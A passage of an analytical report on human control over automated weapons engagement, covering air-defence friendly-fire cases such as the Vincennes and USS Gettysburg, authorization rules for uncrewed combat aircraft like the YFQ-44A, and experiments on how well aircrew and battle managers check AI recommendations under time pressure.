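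A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. Crews may therefore have accepted the label partly because of this training, and not only because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The task force called for more operator involvement and control, which it said would need changes to software, displays and training. Without another source of information, an operator with the authority to refuse would still have had little reason to do so.

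### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The most recent case with a published investigation also involves Aegis. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. Yemen's Houthi forces had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for another missile.

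Several systems that should have identified the jets were working badly or not at all. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the data link that shares positions and identities between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. IFF had also been failing intermittently for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of faults, which includes old IFF data that stayed on the screen and Mode 5 replies that did not appear. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the launches.

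The jets therefore appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The operators had recently taken over from another shift, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that they did not know about the IFF fault. They also believed all the carrier's aircraft had landed. An "unknown" label gives very little information when IFF is broken, but to operators who thought IFF was working, the missing reply looked like evidence that the aircraft was not friendly.

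The correct identity was available on the carrier, where the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that had been reported as a missile. By then the cruiser Gettysburg was already firing, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier's battle watch captain had the power to overrule the cruiser but gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. An order in the first minute might have stopped the second launch.

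In an unofficial account written before the Navy published its findings, Eyer says that one operator did receive a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet, but the ship lost track of the jet during the helicopter landing. The jet was mistaken for a missile when the radar found it again. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer writes that a single program was holding up Link 16 position reports, electronic-warfare reports and Mode 5 replies.

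If that is right, the three kinds of evidence were not independent, because one program could delay or lose all of them. The automatic check before launch would have had the same weakness, since it can block a shot only if the friendly reply gets through. The Navy has confirmed part of this. One officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships generally, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in the system.

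Captain Justin Hodges, the cruiser's commanding officer, made the decision to fire. Published accounts do not give the time he had to decide, but a crew that believes a cruise missile is approaching will usually assume it has only seconds to act. The investigators held him chiefly responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and their criticism that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

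They also found faults beyond the captain's. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (colleagues speaking up firmly when something looks wrong) and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up.

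The investigators judged the decision against the "totality of information available" to the captain. That standard is demanding here because some of the information was on another ship, some had probably never got through the software, and some was held by the previous shift, who had gone off duty. The standard is easier to defend if the captain should have known how unreliable his systems were. The IFF had been failing for weeks, and a commander who knew that should have treated every unknown track near the carrier as quite possibly one of its own aircraft.

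### Losses in the Iran war of 2026

Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service list three more losses to friendly fire, all US F-15Es destroyed over Kuwait during the US campaign against Iran. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, writes that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down in March. Without a published investigation, it is unclear what the operators' displays showed, whether the weapons were in an automatic mode or how long anyone had to decide. The losses therefore cannot yet be attributed to software or human failure.

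A later case may be closer to air-to-air combat. On 4 December 2026 an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the statement came two days later, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. An unnamed official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet. Neither report gives the distance, the weapon or the means of identification, and the investigation is still under way. The Pentagon has since announced that it will use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire" for all such events, though neither term specifies whether a sensor, a program or a person made the error.

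### Bad labels and misread data

The Patriot and Vincennes errors need different remedies. In the Patriot cases, the system attached the wrong label and people accepted it, so crews needed a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first. On the Vincennes, the system recorded the correct altitude, but people misread it or did not look, so the crew needed a display that made it hard to miss. Crowe recommended better displays for Aegis, including one that showed whether a track was ascending or descending.

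Another person approving the shot would have helped only if that person had seen different evidence. Neither the task force commander who gave Rogers permission nor the officer who passed on the report of a descent had seen any. The lawyer on the Truman did see something different from the cruiser's crew, but too late.

The Gettysburg case combines both problems, because software failed to show some correct information and people treated its absence as meaningful. One useful remedy would be to display the health of each source next to the label it supports, so that "no friendly reply" would appear alongside "IFF unreliable since 18:00". The crew on watch could then see the fault even if the previous shift forgot to mention it.

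Defenders of automation can reasonably argue that software would have prevented some of these shots. Fear does not affect a program, and it would not have mistaken a rising altitude for a falling one. On the Vincennes, even a simple alert could have warned that the track described as descending was climbing. On the Gettysburg, a working IFF program would have blocked the launch however sure the captain was. Automation also gives crews more time. Crowe credits Aegis's long-range radar with giving operators longer to gather data, although this helped much less near an airfield only 47 miles from the ship.

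The accident record also leaves out successes, because investigators study the shots that killed friends or civilians, and nobody publishes a count of the times a friendly reply stopped a launch. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the Houthis tried to attack US Navy ships more than 200 times, and more than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting by the time the investigation came out. Crews without automatic tracking might well have lost a ship or shot down more of their own aircraft. A handful of investigated failures can show how errors happen, but not whether automation makes them more or less common.

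Whether full automation would have saved Flight 655 depends on the doctrine the crew had entered. Software would not have misread the altitude, so under a rule that required an attacker to be descending, it would not have fired at the climbing airliner. Under a rule to fire at any "assumed enemy" track within 20 miles that had ignored warnings, it would have fired sooner than Rogers did. He held back at that distance because of the missing radar signals, which gave the crew another ten miles in which to notice their mistake.

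The check Eyer describes protects only aircraft with the right codes. An airliner cannot send a Mode 5 reply, so to protect it, software would need a separate check against civil transponder codes, flight plans and air corridors. Crowe's objection applies to that check too, since an attacker can imitate most of those signs. A commander who lets those signs block a shot accepts some risk to the ship to protect airliners.

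The pilot of a single-seat fighter faces the same problem but has to judge the label, the geometry and the shot alone, whereas a cruiser has a room full of operators, any of whom might notice a contradiction. An automatic check for friendly replies is therefore even more useful in a cockpit, but an undetected fault in it is also more dangerous.

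## Who may release a missile from an uncrewed fighter today?

The US Air Force says that only a human operator may decide to release a missile from a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). But in its published accounts of the test firings, it doesn't specify how specific the operator's order has to be or how long before launch the operator can give it. This hardly matters in a crewed fighter, because the person who decides to fire is in the aircraft and usually presses the button straight away. An uncrewed fighter may receive an order over a radio link, then fly for a minute or more to get into position before launching.

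### The American test shots

Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury was the first CCA to fire a missile. The caption of an official U.S. Air Force photograph, *Test phase*, dates the flight to 10 July 2026. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, on the sequence of events. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track. An operator then tasked the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired an AIM-120 "as instructed".

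Shushnar does not say whether the missile launched seconds or minutes after the order, or where the operator was. The operator was probably on the ground, since the F-22 is the first fighter due to work with CCAs and no F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A in flight until October. Shushnar also calls the shot "beyond-line-of-sight", which may describe the control link or may only mean that the target was far away. If he meant the link, the order reached the aircraft through a satellite or some other relay, which adds a delay and one more thing that can fail.

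The target was digital, so the software received a track for an aircraft that wasn't there. The missile was real but inert, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, stressed in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) that the missile "was tracking the target". A simulated aircraft reflects no radar signal, so he probably meant that the missile steered by the target data it received rather than by its own radar. The shot tested the path from order to launch, but not whether anyone would have told a fighter from an airliner.

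The other CCA, the YFQ-42A Vengeance from the US drone maker General Atomics, fired an AIM-120 in November 2026, also at a digital target. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the test took place over the China Lake range in California. There is no step-by-step account of this shot like Shushnar's. According to the Air Force release quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), earlier flights with inert missiles checked that the aircraft executed operator commands "precisely". That check does not show how much the commands left for the aircraft to decide.

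### Two statements in one press release

The U.S. Air Force announced the July shot in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which says that a CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the next paragraph, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapon programmes, says the tests confirm that these aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

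The two statements use nearly the same words, one for what a CCA will never do and the other for what it has just done. They are compatible if "sequence" means the steps that follow a human decision. How much this leaves to software depends on where the decision ends and the sequence begins, and at least three arrangements would be consistent with both statements.

One form of authorization is approval at launch, in which the operator looks at a track and orders an immediate shot at it, and software then passes the target data to the missile and releases it. Air Data News describes the test in roughly this way, with the aircraft completing the sequence after a human authorized it, but the outlet is paraphrasing the Air Force.

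In another arrangement, the operator assigns a target by picking the track and ordering the aircraft to engage it, and software chooses the route and when to fire. Shushnar's phrase "tasked the aircraft to engage" fits this arrangement well. So does White's mention of parameters, since an operator who approved each launch on the spot would have little need for them.

In the loosest arrangement, the pilot sets limits before or during the flight on the area, the period and the kinds of track the aircraft may attack, and software selects any target that meets them. Someone could argue that by setting the limits, the human made the release decision in advance. That is a strained reading of "exclusively with a human operator" and hard to reconcile with the promise that CCAs will not employ weapons autonomously, but the word "parameters" does not rule it out.

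| | Approval at launch | Assigned target | Preset limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the order covers | One shot at one track, now | One track, at a moment software chooses | Any track that meets the conditions |
| How long it stays valid | Seconds | Until launch, cancellation or expiry | Perhaps a whole patrol |
| Can software pick another target? | No | No | Yes, within the conditions |
| If the control link fails | No further shots | Depends on whether the order lapses | Depends on whether the limits lapse |

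Only part of one of the four facts in the table is public. Anduril's account mentions a single target track and an order to engage it, so the July order was apparently specific. The Air Force's release does not cover how long an order lasts, whether the aircraft may switch targets or what happens when the link fails. The test used only one digital target, so it could not have shown whether switching is allowed.

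Both CCAs are due to take part in Emerald Flag, an exercise in December 2026 that may provide more details, though probably not many. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force would release "limited details" afterwards and would not discuss its test plans beforehand. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an opponent who knew how long an order lasted could try to wait for it to expire. It is harder to see what an opponent would gain from learning whether a CCA needs a new order before it attacks a different aircraft.

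### How an order goes stale

Suppose an operator orders a CCA to engage a bomber 80 kilometres away that is heading for a friendly base. Ninety seconds later the bomber turns for home. If the operator must approve the launch, they would see the turn before deciding. If the operator has only assigned the target, the aircraft might fire anyway, because the track is the same and the order still stands. A time limit or a condition such as "only while it is closing on the base" would help, but someone has to think of the condition beforehand.

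A ban on switching targets also does not fully prevent the CCA from attacking an aircraft nobody chose. If two aircraft cross and the software attaches the track to the wrong one, the CCA will attack that aircraft while still following its order. The operator has a chance of noticing the swap only if the display shows that the two tracks merged for a while.

Preset limits share a weakness with the doctrines that Aegis crews enter. Both have to use something measurable, such as a missing friendly reply, as a proxy for "hostile". Preset limits also apply to aircraft the pilot has never seen. An airliner at 900 kilometres an hour crosses a box 50 kilometres wide in 200 seconds, so several could pass through during a twenty-minute patrol even if the box was clear of civilians when the pilot set the limits.

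The hardest choice is what a CCA should do when it loses its radio link. If it holds its fire, an enemy can disarm it by jamming, so an air force that plans to fight a well-equipped opponent has good reason to object. If it carries on with its last order, the operator can no longer cancel that order. The Air Force writes in a press release that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". Taken literally, that would require a CCA without a link to hold its fire, since nobody is in control of it, but the sentence is a statement of principle and may not describe what the software does.

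A compromise would give the aircraft a short time, say fifteen seconds, to finish attacking an assigned target, and then cancel the order unless the operator renewed it. An opponent could still delay a shot, but the order could not stay in force long after the situation changed. The right time limit depends on how long an attack usually takes and how crowded the sky is, so it would have to differ between a war over open ocean and a patrol near an airport.

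These choices may be set in operating procedures as much as in code. In April 2026 the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit finished an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards. *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes it as a way to inform tactics and procedures early. If the rule on expired orders is in the procedures, a commander could tighten or relax it overnight.

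### Authorization from another aircraft

The division of work is clearest in published accounts of Australia's test. On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet from Boeing's Australian branch, shot down a jet-powered target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. Two crewed aircraft took part: an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, which carries a long-range radar and a team of controllers.

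According to Boeing (2025), the three aircraft took off from separate places, and an operator on the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28 once it was airborne. The F/A-18F flew in formation with the MQ-28, identified and tracked the target, and shared the data with the other two. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position, received authorization from the E-7A, and destroyed the target with an AIM-120.

Boeing lists the authorization after the aircraft's move into position. If that was the actual order, the approval came closer to launch than Anduril's account of July suggests, and the operator could consider the target's latest movements. The Super Hornet's crew was to identify the target and the E-7A operator had the authority to fire, so two people would have had to be wrong for a bad shot to go ahead.

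That protects against a mistake only if the two had separate evidence, which the crew of the Vincennes and the task force commander who gave them permission to fire did not. The E-7A's powerful radar could have provided a second view of the target. Boeing does not say whether the operator used it, though it would have made no difference on a closed test range with one target drone.

Boeing calls the result an "autonomous weapon engagement", although a person on another aircraft authorized it. This supports the milder interpretation of White's statement, because it shows that people in this field use "autonomous" for an aircraft that flies and fires by itself after a human has approved the shot. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about who made the decision from the word "autonomous" in an announcement.

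Slightly earlier, Turkey's Kizilelma uncrewed jet launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a physical target drone, as Trevithick recounts. The radar-guided missile destroyed the drone. Trevithick dates the firing to December 2025, but TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reproduces a Turkish post about it from 30 November, so late November is more likely. The Turkish and Australian firings are much better evidence on whether an uncrewed jet can shoot down another aircraft than the American ones, which had no physical target. Neither article goes into detail about who authorized the Turkish shot.

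### Control from the F-22

The Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct CCAs from their own cockpits, beginning with the F-22. In the first attempt, on 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over the Nevada test range used a tablet to control an older drone, the General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger jet (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). In a later test, the pilot told an MQ-20 to manoeuvre, change its route, fly a combat air patrol and carry out simulated engagements (The Aviationist, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*, 2026).

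CCAs flew alongside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, but the fighter pilots did not control them until early October. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that an F-22 pilot then gave "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

A high-level directive is meant to leave more to the software than a detailed one. This is mostly harmless in flying, where "patrol 30 kilometres north of me" lets the software choose the speed and turns, and a poor choice wastes some fuel. When the directive concerns weapons, "engage that track" gives the software an assigned target, whereas "keep that area clear" would amount to giving it preset limits. A pilot could give either directive with a couple of taps on a screen. The Air Force has not released the wording of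 the October directives, so it is unclear which kind the software accepted.

The flight also involved no missile, so it tested only a fighter pilot's control of a CCA. The July shot did test the release, but apparently without a fighter pilot. Combining the two would add a difficulty, because an operator at a ground station can watch one aircraft, but an F-22 pilot also has a fighter to fly and may be under attack. That makes the broader kind of order more tempting.

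### Production before the software is settled

In June 2026 the Air Force gave both companies contracts to start production. DefenseScoop reports that it aims to buy more than 150 CCAs before the end of the decade, and Rogoway gives a further target of at least 500 by 2032. An Air Force official said in June that the aircraft had met the goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A, which would be about $28 million each. The 2027 budget request includes nearly $1 billion to buy them and $1.37 billion for further development.

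Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the software that flies the mission, and the Air Force expects to pick a main supplier in 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force reaches CCA milestone with live-firing of missile* (2026). The July shot used Anduril's Lattice. If another company wins, different software will interpret an order to engage, even if the aircraft is the same, and the July result will be weaker evidence about the CCAs that squadrons receive.

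This order of events also means the Air Force can still write its answers on expiry, switching and lost links into the software requirements, which is much easier than changing them across 500 aircraft.

### After the missile has left

The Air Force promises control "at all times" over "the platform", meaning the aircraft, but not over the missile. An AIM-120 still receives updates on its target for most of a long shot, so in principle the launching side can partly influence where it goes. Redirecting it would mean sending updates for a different position, and aborting the attack would require a command that made the missile destroy itself or stop homing. The Air Force, Anduril and Boeing mention neither possibility in their accounts of these firings.

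Cutting off the updates would not abort the attack, since the missile would still head for the target's last predicted position. If an operator had just realized that the target was friendly, cutting them off could be the worst option, because the aircraft would probably still be near that position, perhaps with others around it. Steering the missile towards empty sky would be safer, if the system allowed it and there was enough time.

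Redirecting a missile to a second target is a new attack, so the operator would have to identify that target and confirm permission to attack it, all within a few seconds. It may well be wiser to waste the missile than to redirect it.

An uncrewed fighter also adds a communication link between the operator and the missile. A pilot in a crewed fighter sends a command straight to the missile, but the operator of a CCA has to send it through the aircraft, so both links must work at that moment. However, a CCA has no pilot who needs to turn away and escape, so a commander can accept more risk and let it support its missile for longer. That would keep intervention possible until the missile's own radar takes over, provided the CCA survives.

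A hypothetical timeline shows how far the last effective choice can move. An operator orders an attack on an assigned target, and the CCA takes 60 seconds to get into position. The missile then flies for 36 seconds, the longer of the two times in Sun and Tan's simulated launch, and guides itself for the last 10 seconds. The target flies at 900 kilometres an hour.

| What the operator can still do | Last effective choice | Time before impact | Distance the target covers after it |
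|---|---|---|---|
| Abort the missile until its own radar takes over | 86 seconds after the order | 10 seconds | 2.5 km |
| Cancel the order until launch, but not recall the missile | 60 seconds after the order | 36 seconds | 9 km |
| Nothing, because the link failed right after the order and the CCA carried on | The order itself | 96 seconds | 24 km |

In practice, these times would be even shorter, because the operator takes a few seconds to notice a problem and the command takes time to arrive. With preset limits and no working link, the pilot's last effective choice would be setting the limits, perhaps twenty minutes before impact.

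In this example, a dependable way to cancel before launch is more useful than a way to abort afterwards. It lets the operator make the last choice 60 seconds later, while an abort command adds at most another 26 seconds. It is also simpler to build, because it needs no change to the missile, and simpler to test, because the aircraft only has to hold its fire when told to. A demonstration in which the operator ordered an attack and then cancelled it just before launch would show more about human control of a CCA than another successful shot.

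## Can a person check the recommendation in the time available?

A pilot can sometimes check a recommendation to fire while there is still time to fire, but usually only if someone has already identified the target. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the time available. Measuring how well people use that time takes experiments, and few have involved aircrew.

### A time budget

Suppose two groups of fighters approach each other head-on at a combined 600 metres a second. One side detects the other at 120 kilometres and plans to launch at 60 kilometres, which leaves 100 seconds between detection and launch. If identification takes 40 of those seconds, 60 remain, and an operator with four recommendations to check has 15 seconds for each. The table changes one assumption at a time.

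| Change | Detection to launch | Left after identification | For each recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 s | 60 s | 15 s |
| Detection at 180 km | 200 s | 160 s | 40 s |
| Detection at 90 km | 50 s | 10 s | 2.5 s |
| Closing speed of 900 m/s | 67 s | 27 s | 7 s |
| Identification finished before detection by the fighter | 100 s | 100 s | 25 s |
| Eight recommendations | 100 s | 60 s | 7.5 s |

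Because identification takes a fixed 40 seconds, halving the total time cuts the time for checking to a sixth. The example also assumes that one identification covers all four targets. If each target had to be identified separately, identification would take 160 seconds and the operator would run out of time before checking anything.

Pilots can gain time by turning partly away, which slows the approach, but they may lose a good firing position. They have less time if the opponent has longer-range missiles, because they have to decide earlier. The time budget also leaves out the other things they have to do, such as flying, talking on the radio and watching for incoming missiles.

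The timing of the recommendation also matters. If the software shows its cue only at 60 kilometres, the operator has no time set aside for a check. A 15-second check would then bring the two sides 9 kilometres closer.

### Three to eight aircraft for one pilot

The number of simultaneous recommendations will depend partly on how many uncrewed aircraft each pilot directs. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports proposals ranging from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, and says it is unclear how many the US Air Force now expects. If every aircraft produced a recommendation at the same moment and the pilot had one minute to check them all, a pilot with three aircraft would have 20 seconds for each and a pilot with eight would have 7.5. Simultaneous recommendations from every aircraft are quite plausible during a large raid, though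 they would be unusual on a quiet patrol.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned on 1 December 2026 that the service could give people more data than they can handle once it had connected all its sensors. He said the mental load on operators in general was already "literally overwhelming". He wants to make the choice of what to shoot "largely intuitive", and gave the phone as an example of a complex machine that is simple to use.

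A simpler display would save time, but the simplest, a bare cue to shoot, would leave the pilot almost nothing to check. People often make intuitive decisions without looking at much evidence, and a mistaken launch is usually harder to undo than a wrong tap on a phone.

### What aircrew managed in ten seconds

*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to this situation, from the research centre of the French air force academy. In it, 40 military aircrew flew low over terrain for 15 minutes in a virtual-reality fighter cockpit. Every 90 seconds a simulated drone proposed a target, with a picture and a short statement about where the target lay relative to a reference object. The participants had up to ten seconds to judge whether the statement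 was correct.

In the first flight, participants were wrong 51 per cent of the time in the group that would serve as a control and 48 per cent in the group that would receive training. Half of the statements were true, so guessing would have done as well. The two groups took an average of 7.9 and 7.5 seconds to answer, which is about as long as a pilot with eight simultaneous recommendations would have in the example above. Participants did almost no useful checking in that time.

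Eighteen participants then practised the task on an ordinary computer for about 45 minutes, with feedback after each of 160 answers. The other 22, the control group, did not practise. When everyone flew again the next day, the trained group's error rate had fallen to 25 per cent and the control group's to 43 per cent. The trained group also answered faster, taking 6.0 seconds compared with the control group's 7.1.

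Such a large improvement from so little practice is encouraging, but the trained group still got one in four questions wrong, even though it had practised exactly the kind of question on the test. The participants, who were 24 years old on average, judged only positions, not whether a target was hostile. They also had 90 seconds between requests, an easier schedule than that of a pilot who receives several recommendations at once.

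Both groups reported a similar drop in workload on the second day, although one had improved much more than the other. An air force would therefore learn little about how well pilots were checking recommendations by asking them whether the workload felt manageable.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice

The French results do not measure automation bias directly, because half the errors in a yes-or-no task could come from rejecting good proposals. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment that does, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, but this tendency levelled off among people with the most background in AI.

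Three years later, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

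In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Those are percentages of all trials, including the ones in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

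Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and say they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But the 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice would produce (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 is 524), so the analysis may have included trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer. If it did, a cadet who was right at first and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

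The cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when its testing was described as still under way (4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to the public's answers. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against the public's 52 per cent.

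These results show that trained people do not automatically accept a machine's recommendations. But the conditions were favourable, because participants had a still picture, did one task at a time, and had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. A pilot would often see the recommendation first.

The design also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the software gave no alert. *Automation*, an early experiment that compared the same tasks with and without a decision aid, found that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked but led people to miss events it did not report. In air combat, a pilot who spends all their spare time checking the software's four recommendations may never look at a fifth track that the software did not flag.

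More accurate software can make this problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more such errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After many good recommendations, people have little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

### Trusting a group of drones

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested people in a task much closer to the CCA pilot's. Fourteen experienced military pilots and fourteen people with almost no flying experience used a tablet in an F-16 simulator to direct four simulated CCAs. Their mission was to find and destroy ground-based air defences, not aircraft. The training company CAE, which employs both researchers, funded the study.

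Each mission contained five tracks, some real targets and some decoys. The tablet gave each track a confidence score, and participants had orders to treat any score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open the data from each drone's sensors to check the score. In some missions all the scores were right, and in others some or all were misleading.

Participants followed fewer recommendations and identified targets less accurately in the missions with poor or initially poor scores. For both measures, differences between missions accounted for more than half of the variation that other factors did not explain (a partial η² of 0.58 for following recommendations and 0.54 for accuracy). Trust averaged 3.8 on a 1-to-5 scale in the better missions and 2.4 in the worse ones.

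So people noticed that something was wrong but did not fully compensate for it, even though the underlying sensor data was one or two taps away. They were also helped by feedback after each attack or dismissal, when the tablet showed whether the track had been real. A BVR pilot would often lack this feedback, and after firing from 60 kilometres may learn only that the track has disappeared.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that the system's accuracy at the start of a mission set people's trust, which changed little when the accuracy changed later. If so, a pilot could keep trusting a system that performed well for the first few minutes, even after jamming or a sensor fault had made it unreliable. But the paper's descriptions of two of the four missions differ between the design and the results, so the finding needs to be replicated.

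The experiment provides less evidence about workload. In half the missions, participants had to avoid some fishing boats that turned hostile, but the researchers suspect this was not demanding enough. In one mission, participants who felt a heavier workload tended to identify fewer tracks correctly (a correlation of −0.45), but there was no clear relationship in the other missions.

A second pilot might catch what the first one misses. Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen (2023), in *Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat*, found that groups of F/A-18 pilots in simulated missions performed worse when their shared picture of the fight was inaccurate. The paper also distinguishes between pilots who are wrong in the same way and those who are wrong in different ways. Pilots whose pictures differ have a chance of noticing the disagreement. If the same software sends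 the same wrong label to every cockpit, the pilots will probably all make the same mistake.

Noticing a disagreement also takes time. Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris's *What we got Here, is a Failure to Coordinate* distinguishes coordination by talking from coordination in which each pilot relies on knowing what the others know. Pilots with 15 seconds per recommendation will mostly have to use the second kind, which gives a wingman few chances to object.

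### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI advice on a larger scale with battle managers, the controllers who direct aircraft from the ground or from a radar aircraft. In its Las Vegas experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), companies get about two weeks to write software for one type of decision, and battle managers then use it in a simulated war.

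*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first round, in April 2025, which set the pattern for later ones. Crews first worked without the new software and then faced similar scenarios with it. Their average decision time with the software was a seventh of what it had been without it, and the software's error rate was about the same as the people's. Because the assisted runs came second, some of the gain may have come from practice.

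DASH 2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best weapon system for an already identified target. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated thirty times as many options as people working alone, with comparable accuracy.

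Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more guarded. He told reporters that the machines produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the machines' plans were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The two accounts are compatible, because people's plans contain mistakes too.

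Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. To review either company's solutions in the same time, a person would have to check one every 0.6 seconds. Only about 70 per cent of one company's solutions were valid before a proposed correction. At that rate, 300 solutions to one problem would include about 90 invalid ones.

In practice, people look at the top of the list. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes a battle manager choosing from ranked lists that often included the software's reasons. The ranking therefore largely determines which options a person considers, and they will probably miss a good option in fortieth place.

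In DASH 3, later in 2025, people and software planned complete courses of action, such as a bomber's route together with its refuelling and electronic support. The best software's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for people, who took about 19 minutes (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). On this task, a person would have needed a good reason to overrule the best program.

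The comparison put the people at a disadvantage, however. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organizers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the people forgot much of it under pressure. The company with the 97 per cent score had cleaned and reformatted the data beforehand. That score was also the best among several tools, while the 48 per cent is for the people as a whole.

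Further rounds have followed in 2026. In May, an experiment called MASH linked software for three successive decisions: what could be done about a target, which weapon to use and what support it needed. One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task and could now do five or six in that time (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Ohlund told reporters that the data was still being analyzed, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

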